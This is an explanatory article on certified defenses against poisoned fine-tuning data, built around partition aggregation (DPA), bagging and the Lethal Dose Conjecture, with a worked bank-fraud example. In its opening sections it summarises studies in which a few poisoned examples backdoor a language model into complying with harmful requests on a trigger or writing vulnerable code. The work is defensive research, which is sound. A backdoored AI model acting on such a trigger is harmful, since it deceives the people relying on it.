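# Certified defenses against poisoned fine-tuning data: voting over linear probes, adapters and few-shot classifiers on a frozen pretrained model

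## How a majority vote over data shards proves resistance to poisoning

Partition aggregation trains a classifier so that a defender can prove, for each prediction, how many corrupted training examples it withstands. The defender splits the training data into disjoint shards, trains one model on each shard and lets the models vote on every new input. Each corrupted example sits in one shard and can change only one vote, so a small number of them cannot overturn a label that wins by a wide margin. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the usual form of the method, known as DPA, in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Training dozens of whole models takes a lot of compute, so a lighter version keeps one large pretrained model fixed and trains only a small part for each shard.

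Suppose a bank wants to classify customer messages as fraud, legitimate or needs review. Its engineers fine-tune a public language model on 10,000 labelled messages. Some of the labels come from a contractor and some of the messages from a public complaints forum, and the bank can't verify all of this data. A scammer who wants his messages to pass as legitimate could post a few dozen examples containing the same odd phrase on the forum, or get a job with the contractor.

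This is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change what the trained model does. With the scammer's odd phrase as a trigger, it would be a backdoor attack, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task, as arguably easier for an attacker to reach than the original training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

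An attacker can succeed with a small number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A low percentage of poisoned data therefore offers little assurance, and a useful guarantee should be stated as a number of poisoned examples.

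Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports an even smaller number. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with an exploitable vulnerability. She ran the fine-tuning herself, so her experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to slip ten examples into someone else's data. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less.

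Partition aggregation does not require the defender to find and remove poisoned examples, a process that can fail in unexpected ways. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on poisoned examples alone, and it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before this training. When they mixed the same kind of poisoned data with clean examples, so that only 20% of the mixture was poisoned, the rate under the triggering prompt rose to 16%. An auditor who tested the suspicious batch by itself would have passed it, though these were small models and purpose-built datasets.

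### Backbones, probes, adapters and few-shot classifiers

The bank's public model has already completed pretraining, a long training run on a very large general dataset. Its main part, the backbone, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. A frozen backbone keeps its weights fixed while a small component on top of it learns the new task.

The smallest of these is a linear probe, a linear classifier on the backbone's output features. It has one weight for each pair of feature and class, plus one constant per class, and it picks the class with the highest weighted sum plus constant. With 1,000 features and the bank's three classes, it has 3,003 parameters.

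A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter acts further inside the network. It keeps the large weight matrices frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter adds the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which have 65,536 trainable entries in total.

A few-shot classifier uses a handful of labelled examples per class, called support examples. A simple one averages the features of each class's support examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average.

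Any of these can serve as a voter, which is the model trained on one shard. The certificate below holds for any kind of voter and is easiest to follow if you ignore their internal workings.

### The algorithm

DPA needs a number of shards *k*, a hash function and a training procedure. For the bank, take *k* = 50.

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example with a fixed hash function. The remainder after dividing that number by 50 decides the example's shard. The 10,000 messages spread out to about 200 per shard.
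2. Train one voter on each shard, with a deterministic procedure: the same shard must always produce the same voter.
3. For a new message, collect the label each voter gives and count the votes for each class.
4. Output the class with the most votes. If classes tie, output the one with the smaller index in a fixed list.

People call this a majority vote, though the winner needs only more votes than any other class.

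The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the bank assigned messages to shards by their position in the file, deleting the first message would move every later one to a different shard and change all 50 voters. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. An ordinary hash of the text would work for the bank.

Making training deterministic also takes some care, because neural network training usually shuffles its data and starts from random weights. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard before training and fix the random seed. They use the shard's number as the seed so that the voters differ and their errors are less correlated.

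### The certified radius and its proof

Write *c₁* for the winning class, *n₁* for its votes and *n_c* for the votes of any other class *c*. The certified radius is the number of poisoned examples up to which the prediction provably stays the same. DPA's radius is

radius = ⌊ ( *n₁* − max over *c* ≠ *c₁* of ( *n_c* + [*c* < *c₁*] ) ) / 2 ⌋

where [*c* < *c₁*] equals 1 if class *c* has the smaller index and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets round down to a whole number.

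The proof is short. Let the attacker make *r* changes, each of which inserts or deletes one example. Each change alters the content of one shard, so at most *r* shards differ from before. A deterministic voter on an unaltered shard casts the same vote as before, so at most *r* votes change. In the worst case every changed vote leaves the winner and goes to the same rival *c*, which leaves the winner with *n₁* − *r* and the rival with *n_c* + *r*. The winner still wins if

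*n₁* − *r* ≥ *n_c* + *r* + [*c* < *c₁*],

where the last term is there because a rival with the smaller index takes a tie. Rearranged, this is 2*r* ≤ *n₁* − *n_c* − [*c* < *c₁*]. It has to hold for every rival, and the largest whole number *r* for which it does is the radius above.

Suppose the bank receives a suspicious message, and 34 voters predict fraud, 10 predict legitimate and 6 predict needs review. The classes are indexed in that order, and ties go to the smallest index, so fraud wins any tie. The closest rival is legitimate, so the radius is ⌊(34 − 10) / 2⌋ = 12.

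| Votes the attacker turns from fraud to legitimate | Fraud | Legitimate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 10 | fraud |
| 11 | 23 | 21 | fraud |
| 12 | 22 | 22 | fraud, by the tie rule |
| 13 | 21 | 23 | legitimate |

Had the bank listed "legitimate" ahead of "fraud", the tie at 22 votes each would go to "legitimate", and the radius would be ⌊(34 − 11) / 2⌋ = 11. The third class doesn't affect the radius, since an attacker would have to change 15 votes to push "needs review" past "fraud".

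The calculation assumes that one planted example can switch any voter to any label the attacker chooses, even when that voter also has 199 clean examples to learn from. Real voters are usually harder to switch, so a certificate that analyses the voters themselves can prove a stronger guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) takes this approach for attacks on labels. DPA's own black-box certificate uses only the vote counts, so it applies to any deterministic voter, including a deep network that nobody can analyse.

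The bank can compute a valid radius from a dataset that may already contain the poison. The theorem covers every dataset within the radius of that one, and the unknown clean dataset is among them if the attacker made no more than 12 changes. In that case, the bank's answer is the same one that clean data would have produced. The answer could still be wrong, because the proof only shows that the poison didn't change it, and a voting ensemble can make mistakes even on clean data.

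### What counts as one poisoned example

The theorem covers general poisoning, meaning arbitrary insertion and deletion of training examples, and measures an attack by the number of insertions plus deletions, so replacing an example counts as two changes. If the scammer edits a forum message, the old text is removed from the shard its hash assigned it to and the new text may go into a different one, so a single edit can affect two voters. A radius of 12 therefore covers 12 planted messages, 12 deleted ones or 6 rewritten ones.

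If the hash covers the label, changing only an example's label (label flipping) counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two shards. If the hash ignores the label, as Levine and Feizi's pixel sum does, the example stays in the same shard, so each flip affects only one shard and the same argument covers 12 flips.

The hash depends only on content, so exact copies of a message all go to the same shard, and a scammer who posts one text a thousand times corrupts only one voter. To corrupt 13 voters, he needs at least 13 different examples that fall in 13 different shards. The guarantee assumes he can arrange this, and it holds even if he knows the hash, the seeds, the honest data and the message he wants misclassified.

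The attacker may also pick a fresh set of poisoned examples for each message he targets. Experiments with DPA report certified accuracy at *r*, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. Since the attacker gets his whole budget anew for every input, this figure understates how well the ensemble would do against a single poisoned dataset used for all inputs. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes a collective certificate for that case, which bounds how many predictions one attack can change together.

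Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, where the test input contains a trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data. For the bank, the radius of a message containing the odd phrase comes from the votes on that message. If voters trained on clean data would call it fraud by 34 to 10, then 12 planted examples cannot make the phrase flip the majority.

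Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image datasets, measuring the number of insertions or deletions against which it certified at least half of the test images. On MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that number was 448 with 1,200 voters and 509 with 3,000. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has about 39,000 images of road signs in 43 classes, it was 20 with 50 voters. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the best result was nine, also with 50 voters. That is one fewer than the ten examples in Paxton-Fear's experiment, although her model wrote code and these classify images. The number is lower for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST mostly because a voter learns less from a small shard of photographs than from a small shard of handwritten digits.

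### Bagging, the random version

An older way to build an ensemble, bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), gives each voter a random subsample of the data instead of a shard of its own. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it at about the same time as DPA. Each voter draws *s* examples at random, with replacement, from the *n* available. If the attacker has altered *r* of them, a voter's subsample misses them all with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the probabilities that a randomly trained voter picks the leading and the second label. Apart from small rounding terms, the prediction then holds as long as

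1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s* < (*p₁* − *p₂*) / 2.

As in DPA, the left side is the share of voters the attacker can affect, and the right side is half the lead. An altered example counts as one change here but as two in DPA, so the two methods' radii are not directly comparable.

Nobody can compute *p₁* and *p₂* exactly because there are too many possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 voters, treat their votes as a sample, and derive a lower bound for *p₁* and an upper bound for *p₂*. The certificate is therefore statistical, and in their default setting the chance that any of the 10,000 test inputs gets a wrong radius is at most 0.001. The method abstains when the two bounds overlap. On MNIST, with subsamples of 100 digits, they report a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. Although its certificate is uncertain, bagging allows voters to share data and use random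 training.

In Levine and Feizi's example of a dataset with 60,000 examples, 50 labels per voter and 200 flipped labels, disjoint shards expose at most 16.7% of voters to a flipped label, compared with 15.4% for random subsets drawn without replacement. In return for this slightly higher exposure, the defender gets an exact certificate from a finite number of voters.

The two schemes are also related. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi define a family of ensembles with DPA at one end and bagging at the other. Ensembles between the two give larger certified radii than DPA on the same data. Chen and colleagues make bagging deterministic, as DPA is, by replacing its random draws with a hash.

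### Fifty models, each with a fiftieth of the data

DPA in its plain form trains every voter from scratch, so it needs many separate models. Training them takes less time than their number suggests, because each voter sees only its own shard. Levine and Feizi's times on CIFAR-10 add up to about 75 minutes for 50 voters and 300 minutes for 1,000 on a single graphics processor. Running the models is a bigger burden. Wang and Feizi note that if each voter keeps the full architecture, one prediction takes *k* times the computation of a single model. The networks in those experiments were also small, and larger models would take far more storage. A language model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 50 separately trained copies would fill 800.

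Sharding also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, a voter trains on 1,000 photographs and gets 56% of test images right, while the ensemble gets 70%. With 1,000 shards, a voter trains on 50 photographs and gets 23%, while the ensemble gets 45%. The defender still wants many voters because a radius can never exceed *k*/2. Even if all 50 of the bank's voters agree, the proof can cover at most 25 planted examples.

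Sharing one frozen backbone eases both problems. The backbone has already learned general features, so each voter has only a small part to train and needs far fewer examples. The bank would store one large model and 50 small add-ons. If the add-ons are linear probes, it would run the large model once per message.

Both of the 2020 papers contain an early version of this. In their variant for label flipping, Levine and Feizi learned features once from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, then trained a linear classifier on those features for each shard. With 1,000 shards of 50 labels each, the average voter was right 76% of the time instead of 23%. That variant guards only against changed labels, because a general attacker could also tamper with the images used to learn the features. Jia and colleagues avoided this weakness by taking their features from Inception-v3, a network pretrained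 on ImageNet, and found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly.

There is a theoretical reason to expect gains of this sort. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if its voters use the most data-efficient learner. The argument rests on a conjecture, but it suggests that the voters are the part to improve. Saving compute may weaken the guarantee in some settings. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends partition voting to text generation, reports that fine-tuning only part of the model cut latency substantially but also weakened the guarantee.

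DPA's proof applies unchanged to voters that share a frozen backbone. The backbone was trained before the bank collected any messages, so inserting or deleting a message cannot alter it, and each message still reaches only one voter. If the bank fine-tuned the backbone on all 10,000 messages before splitting them, every message would influence all 50 voters and the certified radius would be zero. The proof also assumes that the attacker did not influence pretraining, since a flaw in the backbone would reach every voter.

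## How many examples each voter needs, and why that limits the certified radius

The certified radius can't exceed half the number of shards. Write *N* for the number of fine-tuning examples, *k* for the number of shards and *m* = *N*/*k* for the average number of examples in a shard. Then

largest radius = *k*/2 = *N*/(2*m*),

and dividing by *N* gives the largest share of the data that the proof can cover:

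largest certified share = 1/(2*m*).

The share of the data an attacker must poison depends on the size of the shards, not the size of the dataset. One planted example can spoil a whole shard of *m* examples, and the attacker must spoil half of the shards, which takes about one planted example for every 2*m* in the dataset. The bank's shards hold 200 messages each, so its cap of 25 planted messages is 0.25% of the data.

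| Examples per voter | Largest certified share | Largest radius with 10,000 examples | Largest radius with 1,281,167 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 100 | 12,811 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50 | 6,405 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 640 |

The last column uses the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang and Feizi split it into at most 16 shards of about 80,000 images each, which caps the radius at 8 images, or about six in every million. Even with a unanimous vote, the tie rule lowers the radius to ⌊(16 − 1)/2⌋ = 7 for every class except the first on the list.

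Extra clean data still helps the bank, even though it leaves the share unchanged. If the bank collected 100,000 messages and kept its shards at 200, it would have 500 voters and a ceiling of 250 planted messages. If Souly and colleagues' finding carries over, the scammer would still need roughly the same number of planted messages as before to attack an undefended model.

A prediction reaches the ceiling only when the voters are unanimous. If the winning class leads its closest rival by a fraction Δ of the votes, the radius is about *N*Δ/(2*m*). In the bank's example the lead was 24 votes out of 50, so Δ = 0.48 and the radius is 12. Halving the shard size *m* doubles the number of voters, but it raises the radius only if Δ falls by less than half.

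### How many shards a dataset can support

The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a target accuracy. Wang and Feizi divide the size of the dataset by this number to get the data-to-complexity ratio, which they propose as an estimate of the most voters a defender can use without losing much accuracy. If 200 labelled messages are enough to train a good fraud classifier, the bank's ratio is 50. If a better backbone needed only 40, the ratio would be 250, and the ceiling on the certified radius would rise from 25 planted messages to 125.

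The estimate takes little compute, because the defender can train one model on a small fraction of the data and test it. It also shows how much data a large radius can require. If each of a thousand voters needs as many examples as a full training set, the defense needs a thousand times as much data as one classifier. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists this among the main drawbacks of aggregation defenses.

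Wang and Feizi tested the idea on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with voters trained from scratch. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and narrowed it as the number of shards grew. The ensembles took less time to train than a single model on all the data, but were much less accurate.

| Shards | Images per voter | Largest possible radius | One voter's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Ensemble's top-100 accuracy |
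|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | about 427,000 | 1 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | about 320,000 | 2 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% |
| 7 | about 183,000 | 3 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 9 | about 142,000 | 4 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% |
| 16 | about 80,000 | 8 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% |

With 16 shards, the ensemble lost about two thirds of its accuracy to get a proof that can cover at most eight images. The narrower networks explain little of this loss. At four shards, each voter was half as wide as the single model, and a network of that width got 50.7% accuracy when trained on all the images but 24.0% when trained on a quarter of them.

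Voting recovered only part of the lost accuracy, at most about eight points. In theory, weak voters can be accurate together if their errors differ enough, but Wang and Feizi conclude that in practice each voter has to be fairly accurate by itself. By that standard, ImageNet is too small to split into even three shards when voters are trained from scratch.

The last column gives accuracy on an easier task, in which an answer counts as right if the true class is among the ensemble's 100 best guesses. That accuracy fell by only 4.3 points with three shards and 13.9 with sixteen. A coarser task takes fewer examples to learn, so the same dataset supports more voters. This helps the bank, which has three classes instead of 1,000.

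An ensemble may resist more poison than its vote counts can prove. Wang and Feizi also planted images with a black square in the centre and a false label, then counted how often the square made the ensemble give that label. With 32 planted images and a 16-pixel square, the attack worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% of the time on 16 voters, for which the proof covers at most 8 images. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 planted images, the rate fell from 67% to 0.4%. But the 16-pixel square with 1,281 planted images worked 99% of the time against both. Wang and Feizi attribute the gains to poisoning overfitting, their term for an attack getting weaker when the training set shrinks and the percentage of poison stays the same. A defender can't count on this effect, since it depends on the attack.

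### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The ceiling so far applies to one method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, proposes a limit for every defense. Informally, the conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, no defense can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. The intuition is that if an attacker poisons one in every *n* examples, a random draw of *n* examples contains one poisoned example on average.

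The formal statement concerns a single test input *x₀* with most probable label *y₀*:

- Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts *y₀* with probability at least τ, where τ is a constant.
- Then for every training set size *N* and every learner, the attacker has a way of altering the data that brings the probability of predicting *y₀* down to 1 divided by the number of classes or lower, and the expected number of insertions and deletions is at most Θ(1/*n*) · *N*.

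The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. "Every learner" means every learner in a set that depends on the task and excludes learners that ignore their training data. The statement applies to one input at a time, so easy inputs can have a higher lethal dose than hard ones. A handwritten 1, for instance, is easier to recognise than an 8 and should be harder to poison.

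Wang, Levine and Feizi proved results of this form for three artificial tasks.

| Task | Clean examples needed | Share of poison that breaks any defense |
|---|---|---|
| Match *C* clearly separated groups of inputs to *C* labels | order of *C* | order of 1/*C* |
| Memorise unrelated labels for *M* inputs | order of *M* | order of 1/*M* |
| Classify points from *C* overlapping bell-shaped clouds | at least order of *C*/*D* | order of *D*/*C* |

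In the last row, *D* measures how much the two clouds nearest to the test point differ relative to that point. It is small when the clouds are hard to tell apart.

They also proved two general theorems about distinguishing two data distributions. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing δ*N* examples on average. These theorems support the conjecture but don't prove it, because some pairs of distributions take far more than 1/δ examples to tell apart.

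The conjecture looks too pessimistic for very noisy labels. Suppose a task has one input, whose label is "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time. A majority vote among about 160 clean labels then picks the likelier answer nine times out of ten, so with 100,000 labels the conjecture would put the lethal dose at around 100,000/160, or about 600. But "yes" leads by about 10,000 labels, and an attacker needs about that many changes to erase the lead. If the odds are 50.5 to 49.5 instead, the conjecture gives about 6 and the true number is about 1,000. The ratio between the two keeps growing as the odds get closer to even, so no constant factor can correct for it. The conjecture is more believable when the right answer is nearly certain, as it is for most photographs.

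*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) later proved a closely related result for two-class tasks in which an attacker who knows the test input may replace a fraction η of the training examples. If some classifier in the family under consideration makes no mistakes, the best achievable error is proportional to η*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples a learner needs also grows with *d*, so the tolerable fraction of poison is again inversely proportional to that number. This result concerns the average error on the worst possible data distribution, whereas the conjecture concerns each input.

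A linear probe on 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001, so in the worst case it could tolerate poison in only about one example in a thousand, up to a constant factor. It can tolerate more only if the backbone's features make the actual task much easier than the worst case.

When no classifier in the family is perfect, the attacker can do much more damage. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the attacker can then add an error of about √(*d*η), up to logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10 and 0.1% poison, *d*η is 1% and √(*d*η) is 10%. Only a randomized learner can reach this rate, though it still works if the attacker sees the random bits. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that, with little poison, an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 100% on some distributions. DPA is deterministic, so it has this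 weakness, but the hard cases are inputs whose labels are nearly random. The voters would split almost evenly on those inputs, so DPA would certify almost nothing there.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that *n* is usually unknown and hard to determine. They add that the conjecture allows for deletions and for attacks on a single chosen input, so it can overstate the power of an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to raise the overall error. The bank's scammer can easily insert messages, but he cares about particular inputs, so only part of this second objection applies to the bank.

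The conjecture implies that DPA is close to optimal. With shards of size *n* and voters whose lead Δ is at least some constant, DPA's radius is about *N*Δ/(2*n*), which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit of *N*/*n*.

### Does pretraining raise the ceiling?

The case for a frozen pretrained backbone has three steps:

1. Good features reduce the number of examples each voter needs.
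2. Voters that need fewer examples allow the defender to make more shards.
3. More shards raise the certified radius.

There is good evidence that features learned beforehand reduce the need for data, such as the large gain they gave Levine and Feizi's voters. Suya and colleagues found that linear classifiers are hard to poison when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others and the attacker is limited in which points he can choose. With 3% poison and no defense, the best attacks raised the error by less than 4 points on two pairs of handwritten digits but by over 30 points on Enron, a dataset of emails. A good backbone turns raw inputs into features that are closer to well-separated clusters. Enron is the closest of these datasets to the bank's task, so the bank would have reason to check that its backbone separates fraud from legitimate messages.

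Each voter needs labeled examples even when the backbone's features are perfect. The conjecture's matching task models this case, in which the backbone groups inputs by class and keeps the classes apart, but the learner must still find out which label goes with each group. That takes a number of examples proportional to the number of classes *C*, so the number of poisoned examples the learner can tolerate is on the order of *N*/*C*, the number of examples per class. ImageNet has about 1,281 images per class, and an attacker who could relabel most of one class would defeat any learner that relies on the data to match groups to labels.

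Smaller voters allow more shards, but small shards may lack some classes. If a class makes up a share *p* of the data, a random shard of *m* examples has none of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Suppose 2% of the bank's messages belong to "needs review". A shard of 200 messages misses the class 1.8% of the time, and a shard of 50 misses it 36% of the time. A linear probe can't learn a class that is missing from its shard, because training lowers that class's score on every example, and the probe will practically never predict it.

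The bank can calculate how this affects the radius for a message that really needs review by assuming that every voter with examples of that class votes correctly and every other voter votes "fraud".

| Shards | Messages per shard | Correct votes | "Fraud" votes | Radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 49 | 1 | 23 | 25 |
| 200 | 50 | 127 | 73 | 26 | 100 |

Using four times as many voters adds only three messages to the certified radius. The assumption is also generous, since a shard of 50 messages contains only one "needs review" message on average.

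Datasets with more classes need larger shards. If a balanced dataset has 1,000 classes, a shard of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing any given class, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Shards of that size divide ImageNet into only 278 parts, which limits the certified radius to 139 however good the features are.

The bank can't fix this by spreading the "needs review" messages evenly across shards, because a message's shard must depend on that message alone. It could instead let voters abstain. In one experiment, Wang, Levine and Feizi used voters that look for training images similar to the test image and cast no vote if they find none. If the bank's 73 uninformed voters abstained, the radius in the second row would be 63, because an attacker would still have to overcome a lead of 127 votes, and each planted message can change the lead by at most two. A linear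 probe always gives an answer, so the bank would need a separate rule to decide when a message is unlike all of the voter's training messages.

Adding shards raises the certified radius only if the winning class keeps enough of its lead as a share of the votes. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's ensemble could certify a radius of at most 500, but without pretraining it misclassified most test images, so fewer than half could have a certified correct prediction at any radius.

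*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tests all three steps together, with a different way of saving data. Its voters trained on images randomly distorted by AutoAugment, a preset collection of distortions. They matched the accuracy of ordinary voters with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with between a quarter and a third as much on the German traffic signs. The experimenters then increased the number of shards until the voters were only as accurate as before. At a similar certified accuracy, DPA tolerated about twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on the traffic signs. So the reasoning holds for moderate savings in data. A pretrained backbone could save much more, and the main threats to those savings are features that don't suit the task and missing classes.

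### Voters that ignore their data

A pretrained backbone can also produce a large radius even if the voters learn nothing from their shards. Many models can classify inputs from the names or descriptions of the classes alone, and the accuracy they reach this way, without fine-tuning data, is called zero-shot accuracy. If the bank's 50 voters all ignored their training messages and returned the backbone's zero-shot prediction, they would always agree. Every prediction would then get the maximum radius of 24 or 25, depending on the tie rule, although no amount of poisoned fine-tuning data could actually change it.

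This is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which excludes such voters by definition. In the matching task, for example, the conjecture covers only learners whose predictions swap when two labels are swapped throughout the training data. A model that already encodes the meaning of "fraud" fails this condition. Hanneke and colleagues distinguish prediction stability, meaning that the attacker can't change the answer, from the ordinary risk that the answer is wrong. A radius measures only stability, and a classifier that called every message legitimate would be perfectly stable even though it would miss every fraudulent one.

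For this reason, papers should report a radius together with certified accuracy and the zero-shot accuracy of the same backbone. Suppose the public model classifies 80% of the bank's messages correctly without fine-tuning, and the ensemble classifies 90% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 84% at five planted messages and 75% at twelve. If the bank expects up to five planted messages, the ensemble gives it a better guarantee than the public model. If it expects twelve, it would get a better guarantee by discarding the fine-tuning data and using the public model, which keeps its 80% accuracy because the planted messages can't affect it.

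The comparison with the bare model is needed even when the voters learn something. If the bank started every probe from the backbone's zero-shot classifier and allowed only small adjustments, the voters would rarely disagree, so the radii would be large. A certified accuracy of 78% at a hundred planted messages would look impressive to a reader who didn't know that the bare model scores 80%.

Fine-tuning data is worth the risk mainly where the backbone can't predict the label without it. For example, whether a message "needs review" may depend on the bank's own policy, which no public model was trained on. Zero-shot accuracy on such messages is likely to be poor, and the voters could beat it only by learning from their shards.

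## Linear and shallow heads on frozen features

Many engineers already train a small classifier, or head, on the output of a frozen network. Suya and colleagues point out that Amazon SageMaker, a service for building machine-learning models, handles images this way, with a linear model on top of a pretrained feature extractor. It takes only a few more steps to turn one head into a certified ensemble. With 50 shards, the bank would do the following:

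1. Run each of the 10,000 messages through the frozen backbone once and store the features. At 1,000 features per message, this makes a table of 10 million numbers.
2. Hash the text of each message to choose its shard.
3. Fit one head per shard on the stored features and labels. The head can be linear or shallow, meaning a network of only a few layers.
4. Run each new message through the backbone once, give its features to all 50 heads and count the votes.
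5. Compute the certified radius from the vote counts with DPA's formula.

The proof requires that each training message affect only the head of its own shard, and it's easy to violate this by accident. Levine and Feizi found that a published training recipe they used as a baseline rescaled images with constants from the whole training set, even when training on a small subset, so they recalculated the constants for each shard.

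The bank could make the same mistake when choosing its heads' settings. If its engineers tried ten settings and kept the one that worked best on all 10,000 messages, a planted message could influence all 50 heads through that choice. They should fix the settings in advance or choose them separately within each shard. The backbone must also compute each message's features from that message alone. Some networks give slightly different outputs depending on which other inputs they process at the same time.

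### Why a closed-form fit makes determinism easy

Ridge regression is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. It meets DPA's requirement of deterministic training with little extra work because a formula gives its solution directly.

For a shard of *m* examples, let *X* be the matrix with one row of features per example. Let *Y* be the matrix with one column per class, which has a 1 in the column of each example's class and 0 elsewhere. The weights are

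*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A new message with feature row *h* gets the scores *hW*, one per class, and the head votes for the class with the highest score.

The penalty gives the fit exactly one solution. Without it, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the shard equally well, because 200 messages are too few to determine 1,000 weights per class. The fit needs no starting weights, shuffling or random seed. The order of the examples doesn't affect the exact solution, because *X*ᵀ*X* and *X*ᵀ*Y* are sums over examples. Adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits through rounding, so the bank should still sort each shard before fitting.

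Ridge regression is solved by a formula, so an ensemble of ridge heads cannot benefit from giving each voter a different random seed. This hardly matters for linear heads. When Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 linear heads on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 88.97% with one shared seed and 89.02% with separate seeds. On MNIST, where their heads had several layers, separate seeds raised the accuracy of an ensemble of 3,000 voters from 91.6% to 93.9%.

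### SS-DPA: shared features and label flips

Levine and Feizi's Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), the label-flipping variant of DPA, was the first full version of this design. Since the attacker can't change the images, every voter can learn from all of them as long as it uses only its own shard's labels.

Many methods that learn from labelled and unlabelled data together would have to process the whole dataset again for each voter. Levine and Feizi avoided this by using the unlabelled images once, to train the backbone. For MNIST they used RotNet, which learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs they used SimCLR, which learns to give similar features to two distorted copies of the same image.

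They then sorted the images by their pixel values and assigned them to the shards in turn. Changing a label doesn't move an image in the sorted order, so each flip affects only one shard. The certified radius has the same formula as DPA's, but it counts label flips. The voters for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs were linear heads on the SimCLR features, and for MNIST they were the last few layers of the RotNet network.

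Sorting the images and dealing them out makes the shards equal in size, whereas hashing leaves some larger than others. Ten missing examples usually lower a voter's accuracy more than ten extra examples raise it, so equal shards give better voters on average. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, sorting raised the median certified radius from 606 flips to 645. The gain on CIFAR-10 was at most five flips.

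The table compares SS-DPA with ordinary DPA, which trains its voters from scratch. The median is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | DPA accuracy | DPA median (insertions or deletions) | SS-DPA accuracy | SS-DPA median (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 93.90% | 645 |
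| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 97.09% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 96.76% | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 200 | not reported | not reported | 96.34% | 99 |
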